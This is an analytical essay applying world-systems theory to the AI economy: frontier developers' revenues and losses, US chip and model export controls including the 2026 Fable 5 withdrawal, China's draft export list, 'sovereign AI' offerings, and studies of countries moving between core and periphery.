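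Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are not quite comparable. When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share, which Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts at about 20 cents in the dollar. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* reports that 47 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar, or $351 million. Subtracting that would lower the year's revenue by only 8 per cent. Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic, rent it computing power and sell rival models, so they profit from its customers in several ways.

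About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). The source includes no breakdown by country, and OpenAI, still a private company, publishes no equivalent.

Sacra puts Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $80 billion in October 2026. If a third of that, $27 billion, came from foreign sales, and those sales were divided between countries as American cloud exports were in 2023, 2 per cent, or about $530 million, would come from lower-middle-income countries. The real figure is probably higher, because India is one of Claude's largest markets. But $530 million is more than three times what those countries seem to pay American cloud providers for everything else, and about an eighth of what a million full-time labellers would earn at $2 an hour. If these sales keep growing at anything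 like the current pace, they could exceed the labellers' earnings within a few years.

### Do the losses signal a crisis?

Timcke reads the developers' losses as a symptom of a crisis of accumulation, in which investors can no longer find enough profitable uses for their capital. In Marx's theory only labour creates surplus value, so profit tends to shrink relative to investment as companies replace workers with machines. Timcke argues that AI is an extreme case of this, since developers spend enormous sums on chips and energy and comparatively little on wages. They can't charge enough to recover the money, because rivals push prices down towards the cost of running the models, big customers negotiate discounts, and open-weight models limit whatever margin remains.

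Timcke argues that investors keep investing because other industries offer them even lower returns, and so connects the boom with American decline. Timcke expects the boom to end in takeovers, a collapse in share prices, or regulated profits like those of electricity companies.

Most of the company figures behind this argument date from the middle of 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was running at $5 billion a year and investors valued the company at $61 billion. Sixteen months later, revenue was running sixteen times higher, customer payments covered its daily operations, and it had made an operating profit in one quarter. Losses can therefore no longer be called "persistent" across the whole sector.

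Other newer figures support Timcke. Investors valued Anthropic at twelve times its annual revenue in 2025 and at about nineteen times when it went public, so they are counting on even more future growth than before. Anthropic has promised to spend $895 billion, mostly on computing power. The $69.8 billion of this that falls due within twelve months is nearly as much as a year's revenue at October's rate. OpenAI has commitments of $750 billion through 2030 and expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

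A growing company can also lose money every year while each of its models is profitable. If a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $2 billion the year after, but the company spends $5 billion in that second year on training its successor, the accounts show a $3 billion loss. If this explains the losses, they should vanish when growth slows and the company trains less, whereas Timcke's explanation implies that slower growth should expose them. OpenAI's recent results are a first test, and its losses have stayed large while its revenue has been flat. But two months is a short time, and the Journal's sources blame the stall on a disappointing model, GPT-6.2, while Anthropic's revenue was still rising in October.

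Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $130 billion a year, a fifth of the roughly $670 billion that big American technology companies are spending on compute in 2026. If the machines last four years, that spending comes to about $170 billion a year, which is much closer to the two companies' revenue. Many of the machines also serve Google's and Meta's own products. The comparison leaves out electricity, staff and next year's investment, so customers are not yet paying enough to justify the boom, but they are close enough that a crash is far from certain.

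Timcke's point about competition doesn't depend on Marx's theory of value. Economists who reject that theory would also expect low profits in an industry with high fixed costs, low costs for each additional sale and several rivals. The developers' losses don't mean that the industry as a whole earns no surplus, since Nvidia made a net profit of $65 billion in one quarter, almost four times Anthropic's entire revenue. Part of that profit is investors' money that companies like OpenAI pass on to Nvidia, so Nvidia's profits would also fall if investors stopped funding those companies.

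The losses complicate the argument for unequal exchange. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing, and OpenAI spends far more than it takes in. A student in Lagos who uses ChatGPT to prepare for exams is receiving a service that American shareholders are paying for. World-systems theorists could reply that OpenAI is keeping the price low to capture the market and will raise it once people depend on the service. The rent ceiling limits how far OpenAI can raise the price, as long as good open-weight models exist.

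### What users abroad gain and lose

Because users pay less than the models are worth to them, their gains can be many times larger than any rent. One such workplace gain is the 15 per cent rise in output that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among mostly Philippine call-centre agents.

But the Philippines may not keep such a gain. Its outsourcing firms compete for the same foreign clients, and once they all have the assistant, clients can demand a share of the saving. If agents' hourly pay stays the same, a 15 per cent rise in output lets a firm cut its price per call by 13 per cent. In that case American banks and airlines receive most of the benefit, as Emmanuel described for cocoa and Prebisch for raw materials. A hospital in Manila that uses the same tool for its own patients keeps the gain in the country. A country's gain from AI therefore depends less on how much it uses than on whether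 it uses it for exports or for domestic services.

People who work in smaller languages get less for their money. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues found in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023) that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another, because developers design tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens, mainly around English. Newer models have narrowed the gap. Where a sentence still takes twice as many tokens in Amharic as in English, an Ethiopian user pays twice as much to have a model read it, and may get a worse answer. In India, researchers similarly found that commercial speech and face-recognition services that did well on Western tests did much worse on Indian voices and faces (recounted in Galdon Clavell and Magaard, *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, 2026).

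Local firms can now build products that would once have required a research laboratory. A small company can offer farmers advice in Hausa by adding its own knowledge to another company's model. But the supplier may become a competitor, as happened to Spellbook. Anthropic and OpenAI have concentrated on products for large markets such as law and programming, so a company serving Nigerian farmers is probably safer than one serving Nigerian lawyers. Timcke is cautious because of earlier technologies such as the internet. Its use in Africa grew enormously, but most of the income went to American platforms.

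Users also supply data. If the developer trains on the conversation, someone who corrects a chatbot's Swahili does unpaid work that a labeller does for a wage. Like the writing that developers collect without payment, this falls outside unequal exchange in the strict sense, but speakers of languages with little text online contribute the scarcest data. Governments have some ways to bargain over this data. India, Brazil and South Africa have proposed or passed rules that keep certain data inside the country, and several African governments want to tax foreign digital services, though this risks American trade sanctions. Timcke suggests that poorer countries act together and trade access to data for technology or a share of revenue. A firm can avoid giving its data to a developer by running an open-weight model on its own machines, if it can afford them.

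Buyers abroad must also largely take the developers' word for how well a model works. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, of the Eticas Foundation, counted fewer than twenty published independent audits of AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia in ten years. Researchers know of 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Britain, by contrast, has 524 companies that sell checks on AI. Eticas carries out such audits, so it has an interest in more of them. Its three audits covered single-task programs, such as one that matches job seekers to vacancies, rather than general models like Claude. Another of the programs scored 3.9 million children for risk of neglect but in practice detected poverty. Eticas finished that audit in March 2020, and nobody has released it.

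That was a failure of the country's own government, not of a foreign supplier. The difficulty is greater with a foreign frontier model because the developer decides what outsiders may see and can change the model without notice, and its government can force it to withdraw the model. Kenya and Singapore are the only global South members of the international network of AI safety institutes. The network concentrates on dangerous capabilities and does not check, for example, whether a model gives sound medical advice in Luo.

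Open-weight models help here because a university in Nairobi can download one and test it as often as it likes, and nobody can alter that copy between tests. The university still needs chips and staff. Brazil's national AI plan provides $4.25 billion through 2028, of which less than 0.5 per cent, at most about $21 million, is for oversight.

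## Governments that cut off access, and countries that try to avoid it

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most advanced models, released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and most customers did not regain access until 1 July. World-systems theorists expect a powerful state to defend its companies' profits. This order is a good test of that claim because it cost a leading American company sales.

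### Profit or security

Wallerstein thought companies could seldom keep a monopoly without a strong state behind them, and traced this to the lack of a world government. Realists in international relations, such as the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, also start from the lack of a world government. They conclude that each state must protect itself and will give up income to keep a rival weak. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described one way to do this. A state that controls a few hubs through which other countries' trade or payments pass can spy on those countries or shut them out.

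Subsidies for chip factories fit both explanations, since they protect profits and secure the army's supply of chips. The explanations differ on whether a government would let China buy finished chips. A government that wanted to defend Nvidia's profits would stop China from buying the machines that make advanced chips, but would let Nvidia sell China all the chips it could, because Nvidia would lose Chinese sales to Huawei if the chips were banned too. A government that feared Chinese military power would ban both the machines and the chips.

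Exemptions are also evidence of whether controls are meant for security or profit. Controls meant for security should exempt buyers of any nationality who can show that nobody will misuse or resell the chips, while controls meant for profit should exempt American owners. Official statements are weaker evidence, because a ministry protecting a company would also cite national security.

### Chip controls since 2022

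The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, restricted chips and chipmaking machines in October 2022. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) recalls that some commentators saw a return to the Cold War policy of containing the Soviet Union. Nvidia designed slower chips for China, and BIS banned those a year later. Nvidia then designed an even slower one, the H20.

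In April 2025 BIS stopped H20 sales to China with an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence. These letters require no public rule-making, and HSF Kramer (2026) notes that BIS uses them more and more. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold chips and orders. China had provided about 13 per cent of Nvidia's sales in the previous financial year.

The security explanation fits better up to this point, but then the US government began to sell exceptions. In August 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia export the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December it offered the much faster H200 for 25 per cent. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the licensing policy in January. Security alone can't explain why the government would lift a ban in return for a share of the revenue. Officials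 also argued that Chinese developers should stay on Nvidia's software rather than switch to Huawei's, which is an argument for protecting a monopoly.

The Biden administration had planned a much broader system. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, sorted every country into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
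| First | The United States and 18 partners, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Few limits |
| Second | Most of the world, including India, Kenya, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | A cap of about 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, unless operators had special approval |
| Third | Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, and Macau | Effectively none |

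The tiers followed alliances more closely than income, since Switzerland and Singapore were in the second tier with Kenya. The rule would have cost Nvidia sales in well over a hundred countries. But American cloud companies could apply for general approval to build in second-tier countries if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A Kenyan company had no equivalent route. The rule would therefore have restricted Nvidia's monopoly while strengthening the large American cloud companies.

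The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, saying it had "stifled American innovation". Chip companies and several allied governments had protested against it. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possible replacements, including targeted controls on Southeast Asia and other centres of smuggling. BIS eventually chose something close to those targeted controls.

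### The rules now in force

The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally removes most of the three-tier rule, including the control on model weights, and adds two new requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

One concerns data centres anywhere in the world that rent computing power to Chinese companies, which until then could generally do this without a licence. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. BIS calculates this figure for a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so

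989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

If the hypothetical data centre in Johor had 71,000 H100s, it would reach the threshold once Chinese customers rented about 1% of them. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer across several linked sites. A data centre that takes on Chinese customers later needs a licence at that point, and those that already serve them have 90 days to get one.

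The other requirement is a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would go on to other countries. The $3.2 billion gap between Malaysian and Chinese customs records suggests that the risk is real. But buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, so Google can expand in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian company there has to apply for one and wait.

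The exemption has a security rationale, because the US government can more easily inspect and punish an American parent company. It also makes it harder for Malaysian firms to own data centres, when they already pay more for finance. The official statements don't show which motive came first. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule to stop Chinese firms from getting restricted chips through third countries.

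American suppliers bear some of the costs. AIAIAI.FYI (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. Some of the delayed deals may go ahead once licences arrive. Still, a government concerned only with its companies' profits would hardly have stopped Chinese customers from renting American chips.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

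The two models that Anthropic withdrew in June were versions of the same system. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that look for security flaws to fix them.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the order to a warning from Amazon, where a researcher had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter like those BIS had sent to Nvidia. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

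Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it. Under export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident. Read literally, the letter also blocked Americans abroad, although Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions only foreign nationals.

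| Users | Under the order | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| People and companies outside the United States | Barred | Lost both models; Fable 5 returned on 1 July |
| Foreign nationals in the United States | Barred | Lost both models; Fable 5 returned on 1 July |
| Anthropic's own foreign employees | Barred | Could use Mythos 5 again from 26 June |
| Americans in the United States | Allowed | Lost both models; Fable 5 returned on 1 July |
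| Over 100 selected American companies and agencies | Allowed, except for their foreign staff | Could use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, including foreign staff |

Americans lost access because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Its older models stayed available to everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating about Mythos 5 for its foreign partners when the controls were lifted, but announced on 1 July that access to both models was back.

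In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also promised to let government testers examine its most capable models before release, to warn officials quickly about misuse and to give them computing power for research.

The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a regulation on military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to every foreigner. The letter named no military use. The law covers the "release" of technology, and someone who sends a question to a model on an American server never receives its weights or code. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The essay argues that this is a stretch, because BIS has said that merely potential access to a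 technology is not a release. A legal-technology company made a similar argument in a lawsuit on 23 June.

### Whose interests did the order serve?

The order is hard to explain as protection for a monopoly, because it stopped an American company from selling its best product to both allies and enemies. Customers could turn to OpenAI, but on 26 June it confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, thought such limits could give Chinese developers a victory.

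The security explanation also has problems. Anthropic found that much weaker models could write the code that had alarmed officials. One was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that Washington cannot withdraw. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check. If the finding is correct, the order did little to stop hackers.

Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, mentions two other possible motives. Anthropic may have shared a powerful version of Mythos with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission, or the administration may have been continuing its quarrel with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Punishing a disobedient company would fit neither explanation well.

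The damage to sales seems to have been small. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter, although a technology industry source told Axios that foreign customers would now find it harder to commit to American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). The government still has power over new releases. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes a "voluntary" framework for reviewing them, which officials reportedly finished in August but did not publish.

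Under the order, customers abroad were dependent by the usual definition, since a decision in Washington determined which tools they could use. The order applied equally to a bank in Frankfurt and a start-up in Nairobi, and no surplus moved from one country to another. World-systems theorists usually treat dependency as a condition of poor countries, but almost every country, including most of the core, depends on others for frontier models.

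### China drafts its own controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies that companies would need permission to export. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the list includes technologies for models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but it could let foreigners use the model through a website or an app. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

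The American order blocked remote use. China's draft would not restrict it but would control copies, which a government cannot later take back. Letting firms sell the service while guarding the technology is consistent with protecting their profits. It is also a sensible precaution against misuse, which the ministry gives as one of its aims.

The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public, so nobody would lose access to Kimi K3. New open-weight models would go through a simplified licensing procedure. How freely the ministry grants those licences matters to other countries, because Chinese open-weight models are the main substitute for American ones and hold down their prices. If China began to refuse licences, other countries would have to worry about being cut off by China as well as the United States.

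### Europe, the Gulf and Africa look for more control

The European Union's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would require more European ownership and control of cloud services for more sensitive uses. Tech Policy Press describes four levels of requirements. Foreign providers could not run the most sensitive systems, but those serving ordinary businesses would mostly just have to keep the data in Europe. American companies would therefore keep most of the commercial market.

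The act would use public spending to give European cloud companies customers they could not win on price, which is one of the ways Wallerstein thought states create core activities. It would raise costs and, for a time, leave users with sensitive data with less capable services. It might protect a hospital's records from an American court order, but its European provider would still buy chips from Nvidia.

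The Gulf states used their money and cheap energy to bargain for chips. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres there. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 advanced chips each for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, with conditions on security and reporting.

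G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment to win Washington's trust. The Emirates obtained far more computing power than they could have bought from Huawei, but they gave up the alternative supplier that Malaysia has tried to keep. They still need American licences for more chips.

African governments have much less to bargain with. Nigeria and South Africa published draft national AI policies in 2024, and Kenya and Egypt adopted strategies in 2025. All four want more domestic computing power, better data and more trained people, but none of the plans would replace foreign suppliers of advanced chips. Cassava Technologies, a company with African founders, plans to install about 12,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco. Even if each chip were as powerful as five H100s, together they would equal 0.3 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

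Nigeria has also backed a language model for Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo, which its developers adapted from Meta's open-weight Llama. Nigerians can keep using it whatever Meta does, but they will probably have to adapt another foreign model to build its successor. Africa's programmes could still help researchers who until now had no access to advanced chips.

### What "sovereign" products leave with the supplier

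*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, surveyed what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments as "AI sovereignty". It found that these products give countries more control over their data and machines, but often change how those countries depend on the sellers without ending the dependence.

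| Product | What the customer gains | What others can still cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia "AI factory", often run by a national telecoms company | Machines and data at home, under local management | New chips and software support |
| American cloud with added controls | Data stored locally; the customer can hold the encryption keys | The whole service |
| American cloud software run by a local company | Local staff and legal responsibility | Software updates and new chips |
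| Cloud disconnected from the supplier's network | A service that can continue during a dispute | Updates and new chips |
| OpenAI for Countries | Adapted versions of ChatGPT, sometimes local data centres | The model |

France has two companies of the third kind, S3NS, which uses Google's software, and Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. Both have French owners, so an American court would find it harder to demand their data. Microsoft and Amazon run some of their European services themselves and promise to fight any order to suspend them. Meinhardt and colleagues take this promise as an implicit admission that the services remain exposed to American law.

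An order like the one in June, but against OpenAI, could have removed its models from a partner country even if the data centre stood there. A country running an open-weight model on its own machines would have been unaffected. It would be vulnerable to chip controls instead, but only gradually, as its machines aged. Kazakhstan was affected sooner, because American controls on Nvidia chips delayed its first supercomputer.

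Suppliers can also change their plans without a government order. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 OpenAI for Countries projects in June 2026, about half of them linked to data centres. By then, OpenAI had shelved its data centre project in Britain, which the government had counted on. Iceland provided language data in partial exchange for its partnership, so even a small country can have something that a developer wants.

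Governments pursue sovereign AI projects to gain independence, but the projects bring roughly $30 billion a year to Nvidia, the company these governments depend on most. This is 14 per cent of Nvidia's revenue and, at its usual gross margin, yields more than $22 billion in gross profit. Many of these countries could have rented computing power from a hyperscaler, but then Nvidia would have earned its margin on the hyperscaler's chips. Building at home therefore changes who operates and can inspect the machines, but most of the monopoly rent still goes to Nvidia.

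### Lessons from oil

Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare these products with the agreements Western oil companies made in the Middle East before governments there took over the industry. Aramco, then an American company, called its business in Saudi Arabia a partnership and presented itself as a builder of the modern nation. Nvidia describes its work with governments in similar terms. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company settled disputes over its profits with complicated royalty formulas, which turned a political question about who should control the oil into a technical one about percentages.

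New contracts in the 1970s gave the producing countries formal ownership and more authority. But governments that could not examine the companies' operations often had only what one account calls "token authority". A government that owns a data centre could end up in the same position if it lacks the engineers to run it or audit its software. Yew and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how much technology and skill companies actually transfer. Nvidia says it has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India. The training is valuable, but much of it teaches developers to use Nvidia's own tools, which makes switching to another supplier more expensive.

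Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Oil companies came to extract something the host country had, whereas AI companies say they are bringing something it lacks. Nationalising a data centre is also less useful than nationalising an oil field. Saudi Arabia bought Aramco in stages between 1973 and 1980, and the American partners went on running the fields for it. The wells could produce for decades, but a government that took over a data centre would soon have to buy new chips from the same suppliers.

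## Do countries change position?

Saudi Arabia had taken over its oil industry by 1980, and its income per head put it among the world's rich countries. By 1997, after a decade of low oil prices, it had dropped out of the core on Babones's measure. Governments that subsidise chip factories or buy "sovereign" data centres hope their countries will move up and stay there. World-systems scholars predict that few will, and since the 1980s they have counted the countries that did so in the past.

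### Looking for three clusters

Activities move between zones over time, so nobody can draw up a fixed list of core activities and count them. Arrighi and Drangel instead tested whether incomes fit a division into three zones. If most of the surplus goes to places where core activities predominate, the world's people should cluster at three income levels. Modernisation theory implies one cluster, because it expects poor countries to catch up, and dependency theory implies two, so the income data could have contradicted the three-zone division.

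They placed each country's income per head, in dollars at market exchange rates, on a logarithmic scale, where the distance from $500 to $1,000 is the same as from $20,000 to $40,000. They divided this scale into narrow steps, such as $100 to $126 and $126 to $158, and counted each country's whole population at the step for its average income. The chart was jagged because there were only about three countries to a step, so they averaged each step with its neighbours. Three peaks remained, and the dips between them became the boundaries of the zones.

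Arrighi explained in *World Income Inequalities and the Future of Socialism* (1991) that this kind of income comparison measures how much of each other's labour and resources the people of two places can command, not their welfare or productivity. For most of the previous fifty years, the average Brazilian had about an eighth as much command over the rich countries' resources as their residents had over Brazil's. Arrighi warned against reading such a gap as unequal exchange in Emmanuel's sense, because it reflects political and cultural power as well as trade. Three clusters would therefore be evidence of a hierarchy, but not of its cause.

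*Mind The Gaps!* (Grell-Brisk and Chase-Dunn, 2018) notes that economists who do not use world-systems theory have found similar clusters, which they call "convergence clubs". The paper adds that the mechanisms world-systems scholars usually cite explain why inequality persists, but not why there are gaps between the clusters.

The number of clusters also depends on how much researchers smooth the chart. Arrighi and Drangel judged the peaks by eye. *The Stratification of the World Economy* (Arrighi, 1996) then fitted curves with different numbers of peaks and found that three peaks best fitted the data from 1938 to 1994. *The Capitalist World-economy in the Longue Durée* (Karatasli, 2017) tried several degrees of smoothing on the 1960 figures. Light smoothing left many small peaks, and heavy smoothing removed the peaks altogether. Karatasli chose the degree that best reproduced Arrighi and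 Drangel's chart, which makes the two studies comparable but less independent.

### The countries that moved

Arrighi counted a country as having moved only if it went all the way from one peak to another. Between 1938 and 1983 only four countries rose that far. Taiwan and South Korea went from the periphery to the semi-periphery, and Japan and Italy from the semi-periphery to the core. By 1994 Singapore and Hong Kong had also joined the core. Many other countries moved part of the way over a decade or two and then slid back in the next.

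The table shows income per head as a percentage of the average in what Arrighi called the "organic core", the countries of Western Europe, North America and Australasia that had been rich throughout.

| Country | 1938 | 1960 | 1980 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 21 | 23 | 76 | 118 |
| Italy | 32 | 37 | 61 | 75 |
| Spain | 42 | 19 | 48 | 43 |
| South Korea | no data | 8 | 13 | 20 |
| Brazil | 12 | 12 | 18 | 12 |

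Brazil's relative income rose by almost half in the twenty years to 1980, then lost the whole gain in the next eight. Spain regained its position from before the Second World War only in about 1980. Even South Korea, the most admired success of the time, had only reached Japan's position of fifty years earlier.

Babones counted more moves because he drew a single line at each dip and recorded every crossing. Of his 103 countries, 73 stayed in one zone from 1975 to 2002. The other 30, mostly small countries that stayed close to a boundary, crossed a line 75 times. He treated a move as lasting if it held for at least five years. By this standard, eight countries rose, South Korea twice, and nine fell.

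Only South Korea and Malta entered the core, and Babones attributes Malta's rise mostly to its position on Mediterranean shipping lanes. The four countries that left the core (Gabon, Saudi Arabia, Trinidad and Tobago, and Venezuela) were all oil exporters. He found that changes in natural resource prices accounted for most of the lasting moves. This fits poorly with a theory in which a country's rank depends on its activities, because the oil exporters lost rank while still producing oil.

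The boundaries also move. When Algeria entered the semi-periphery in 1998, the zone's lower boundary fell from $1,679 to $1,334 per person (in 1995 dollars), so Algeria may have risen mainly because the countries above it had become poorer. Between 1975 and 2002, income at the core's peak rose from about $13,300 to $23,700, while it fell from $2,700 to $1,900 in the semi-periphery and from $420 to $380 in the periphery. A typical semi-peripheral country in 2002 would have had to quadruple its income to reach the core.

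It is unclear whether 17 countries out of 103 is a small number, because neither Babones nor Arrighi estimated how many would move if nothing held countries back. If the same proportion moved every 27 years, about half of all countries would change zone at least once in a century. The fact that only two countries entered the core is stronger evidence of a barrier than the total number of moves.

### Five centuries of incomes, and China

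Karatasli applied the method to the years from 1500 to 2008, using the economist Angus Maddison's estimates of past incomes, and found a single income cluster for the first three centuries. There were two clusters in the early nineteenth century and three in the late nineteenth, and these three began to break up after 1990. The number of clusters changed during the decline of each leading power, first the Netherlands, then Britain and now the United States. The early figures are very rough, with no estimates between 1700 and 1820. But if they are even approximately right, the three income clusters are little more than a century old, whereas Wallerstein traced the three zones to the sixteenth century.

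By 2008 Karatasli saw four clusters.

| Cluster | Share of world population | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Core | About 15% | United States, Germany, Japan |
| New semi-periphery | About 40% | China, Brazil, Mexico, Malaysia |
| Upper periphery | About 20% | India, Vietnam, the Philippines |
| Lower periphery | About 15% | Kenya, Nigeria, Madagascar |

The rounded shares leave about a tenth of the world unassigned. Most of the countries that supply data labour to American and French companies are in the two lowest clusters.

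Karatasli adjusted incomes for local prices, which makes poor countries look richer than market exchange rates do. At market rates, China's rise was more modest, but the old pattern still broke down after 1990. Grell-Brisk and Chase-Dunn used market rates up to 2015 and found three clusters in every year they charted except 2000, with both China and India in the semi-periphery by 2015. The studies agree that China has left the periphery, but the fourth cluster and India's position are uncertain.

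These studies also agree that the core holds a small share of the world's population. Karatasli estimates that share at about 15 per cent both in the late nineteenth century and today. Sobocinski (2017), in *The Constancy of the Core*, found a similar share over fifty years of World Bank data. Birth rates in the oldest core countries have been low, so newcomers such as Japan and South Korea must have made up for those countries' shrinking share of the world's population.

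China has about 17 per cent of the world's people, so if it joined the core and no country left, the core's share of world population would more than double. No comparable expansion has happened since the core first appeared in these figures. By a rough calculation from 2024 incomes, the average Chinese person earns about a fifth as much as the average person in Arrighi's organic core, about the same ratio as Japan in 1938 and South Korea in 1988. Japan took fifty years, including its defeat in the Second World War, to overtake the core's average income. South Korea has reached about half that average.

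### Semi-periphery, semi-core or new centre?

World-systems scholars disagree about China's rank partly because they measure different things. In *China: Imperialism or Semi-Periphery?* (2021), the economist Minqi Li rejects the claim that China is an imperialist power and calls it semi-peripheral because it still gives up more surplus to the rest of the world than it receives. An article on the Pakistani site Humsub makes the same argument and counts the labour in America's trade deficit as a gift to the United States, which can pay for imports with dollars it prints. According to Spectre's *Explaining Imperialism Today*, several other Marxist authors also use the transfer of surplus as the test and reject the idea that China is becoming a rival to the core.

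Demirel (2024), in *Anarchy in the World-System*, looks at power instead and places China and Russia in a "semi-core", because they are trying to build an alternative to American leadership without leaving capitalism. Demirel, Özekin and Özekin developed the idea in a 2026 article, which Roy and Pasciuti (2026) summarise in their *Editor's Introduction* to the Journal of World-Systems Research. They argue that the American-led order is weakening but has no successor. Meanwhile, semi-peripheral states gain some freedom by dealing with both sides, although the inequality between zones remains. Malaysia's data-centre policy is a good example of this freedom, but Washington can still require a licence for the chips.

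In *Theorising the Interregnum*, also from 2026, Wilkinson adopts the term and adds a class argument. Technical workers maintain the rival infrastructures of the West and the semi-core, and Wilkinson hopes they will ally with the lower-paid people who label data. The two groups' interests may differ, however, because engineers at an AI company often own shares in it, and cheaper labelling makes those shares worth more.

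Demirel and co-authors single out China and Russia as the "semi-core". Russia's inclusion shows that the category is based on power rather than production, because Russia makes no advanced chips, has no frontier AI developer and so plays a very small role in the AI supply chain. Military strength is one possible basis for the category. Grell-Brisk and Chase-Dunn ranked countries by military spending and found that China, Russia, India and, in most years, Brazil belonged to the military core, although their incomes were semi-peripheral. But a category defined by military strength and middling income would also include India and Brazil.

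Other writers add new tiers. Cheng and Zhai (2021), in *China as a "Quasi-Center" in the World Economic System*, place China just below the core, based on its output, trade, finance, foreign investment and aid. Kalashnikov (2025), in *Internationalization of China's Economy*, expects countries that combine digital technology with their own industry to form a new tier above today's core, with China leading the way.

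*Understanding Divergent Convergence* (Fernández, 2026), the most detailed of the 2026 articles, deals more with growth than with rank. It argues that China and its neighbours, which it calls "Sino-Asia", have become a new centre of accumulation, where capital expands fastest. China's economy grew by an average of 8.3 per cent a year between 1990 and 2023, compared with 2.4 per cent in the United States and 2.6 per cent in Latin America. Manufacturing makes up 27 per cent of China's output, about twice Latin America's share.

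Fernández combines three explanations. The first, from Arrighi, is that owners in a declining centre turn to finance while production moves elsewhere. This explains why a new centre could arise, but not why it arose in Asia rather than in Latin America or Africa. For that, Fernández turns to Prebisch's followers, who recommended industrialisation, better technology and regional trade. East Asian countries do about 57 per cent of their trade with one another, compared with about 16 per cent in Latin America and 15 per cent in Africa. The third explanation is the state's ability to direct credit and discipline companies, much as Amsden and Wade argued about South Korea and Taiwan. Together, these explanations give national governments a much larger role than Wallerstein did, and they attribute a country's rise more to its own efforts than to outside invitation.

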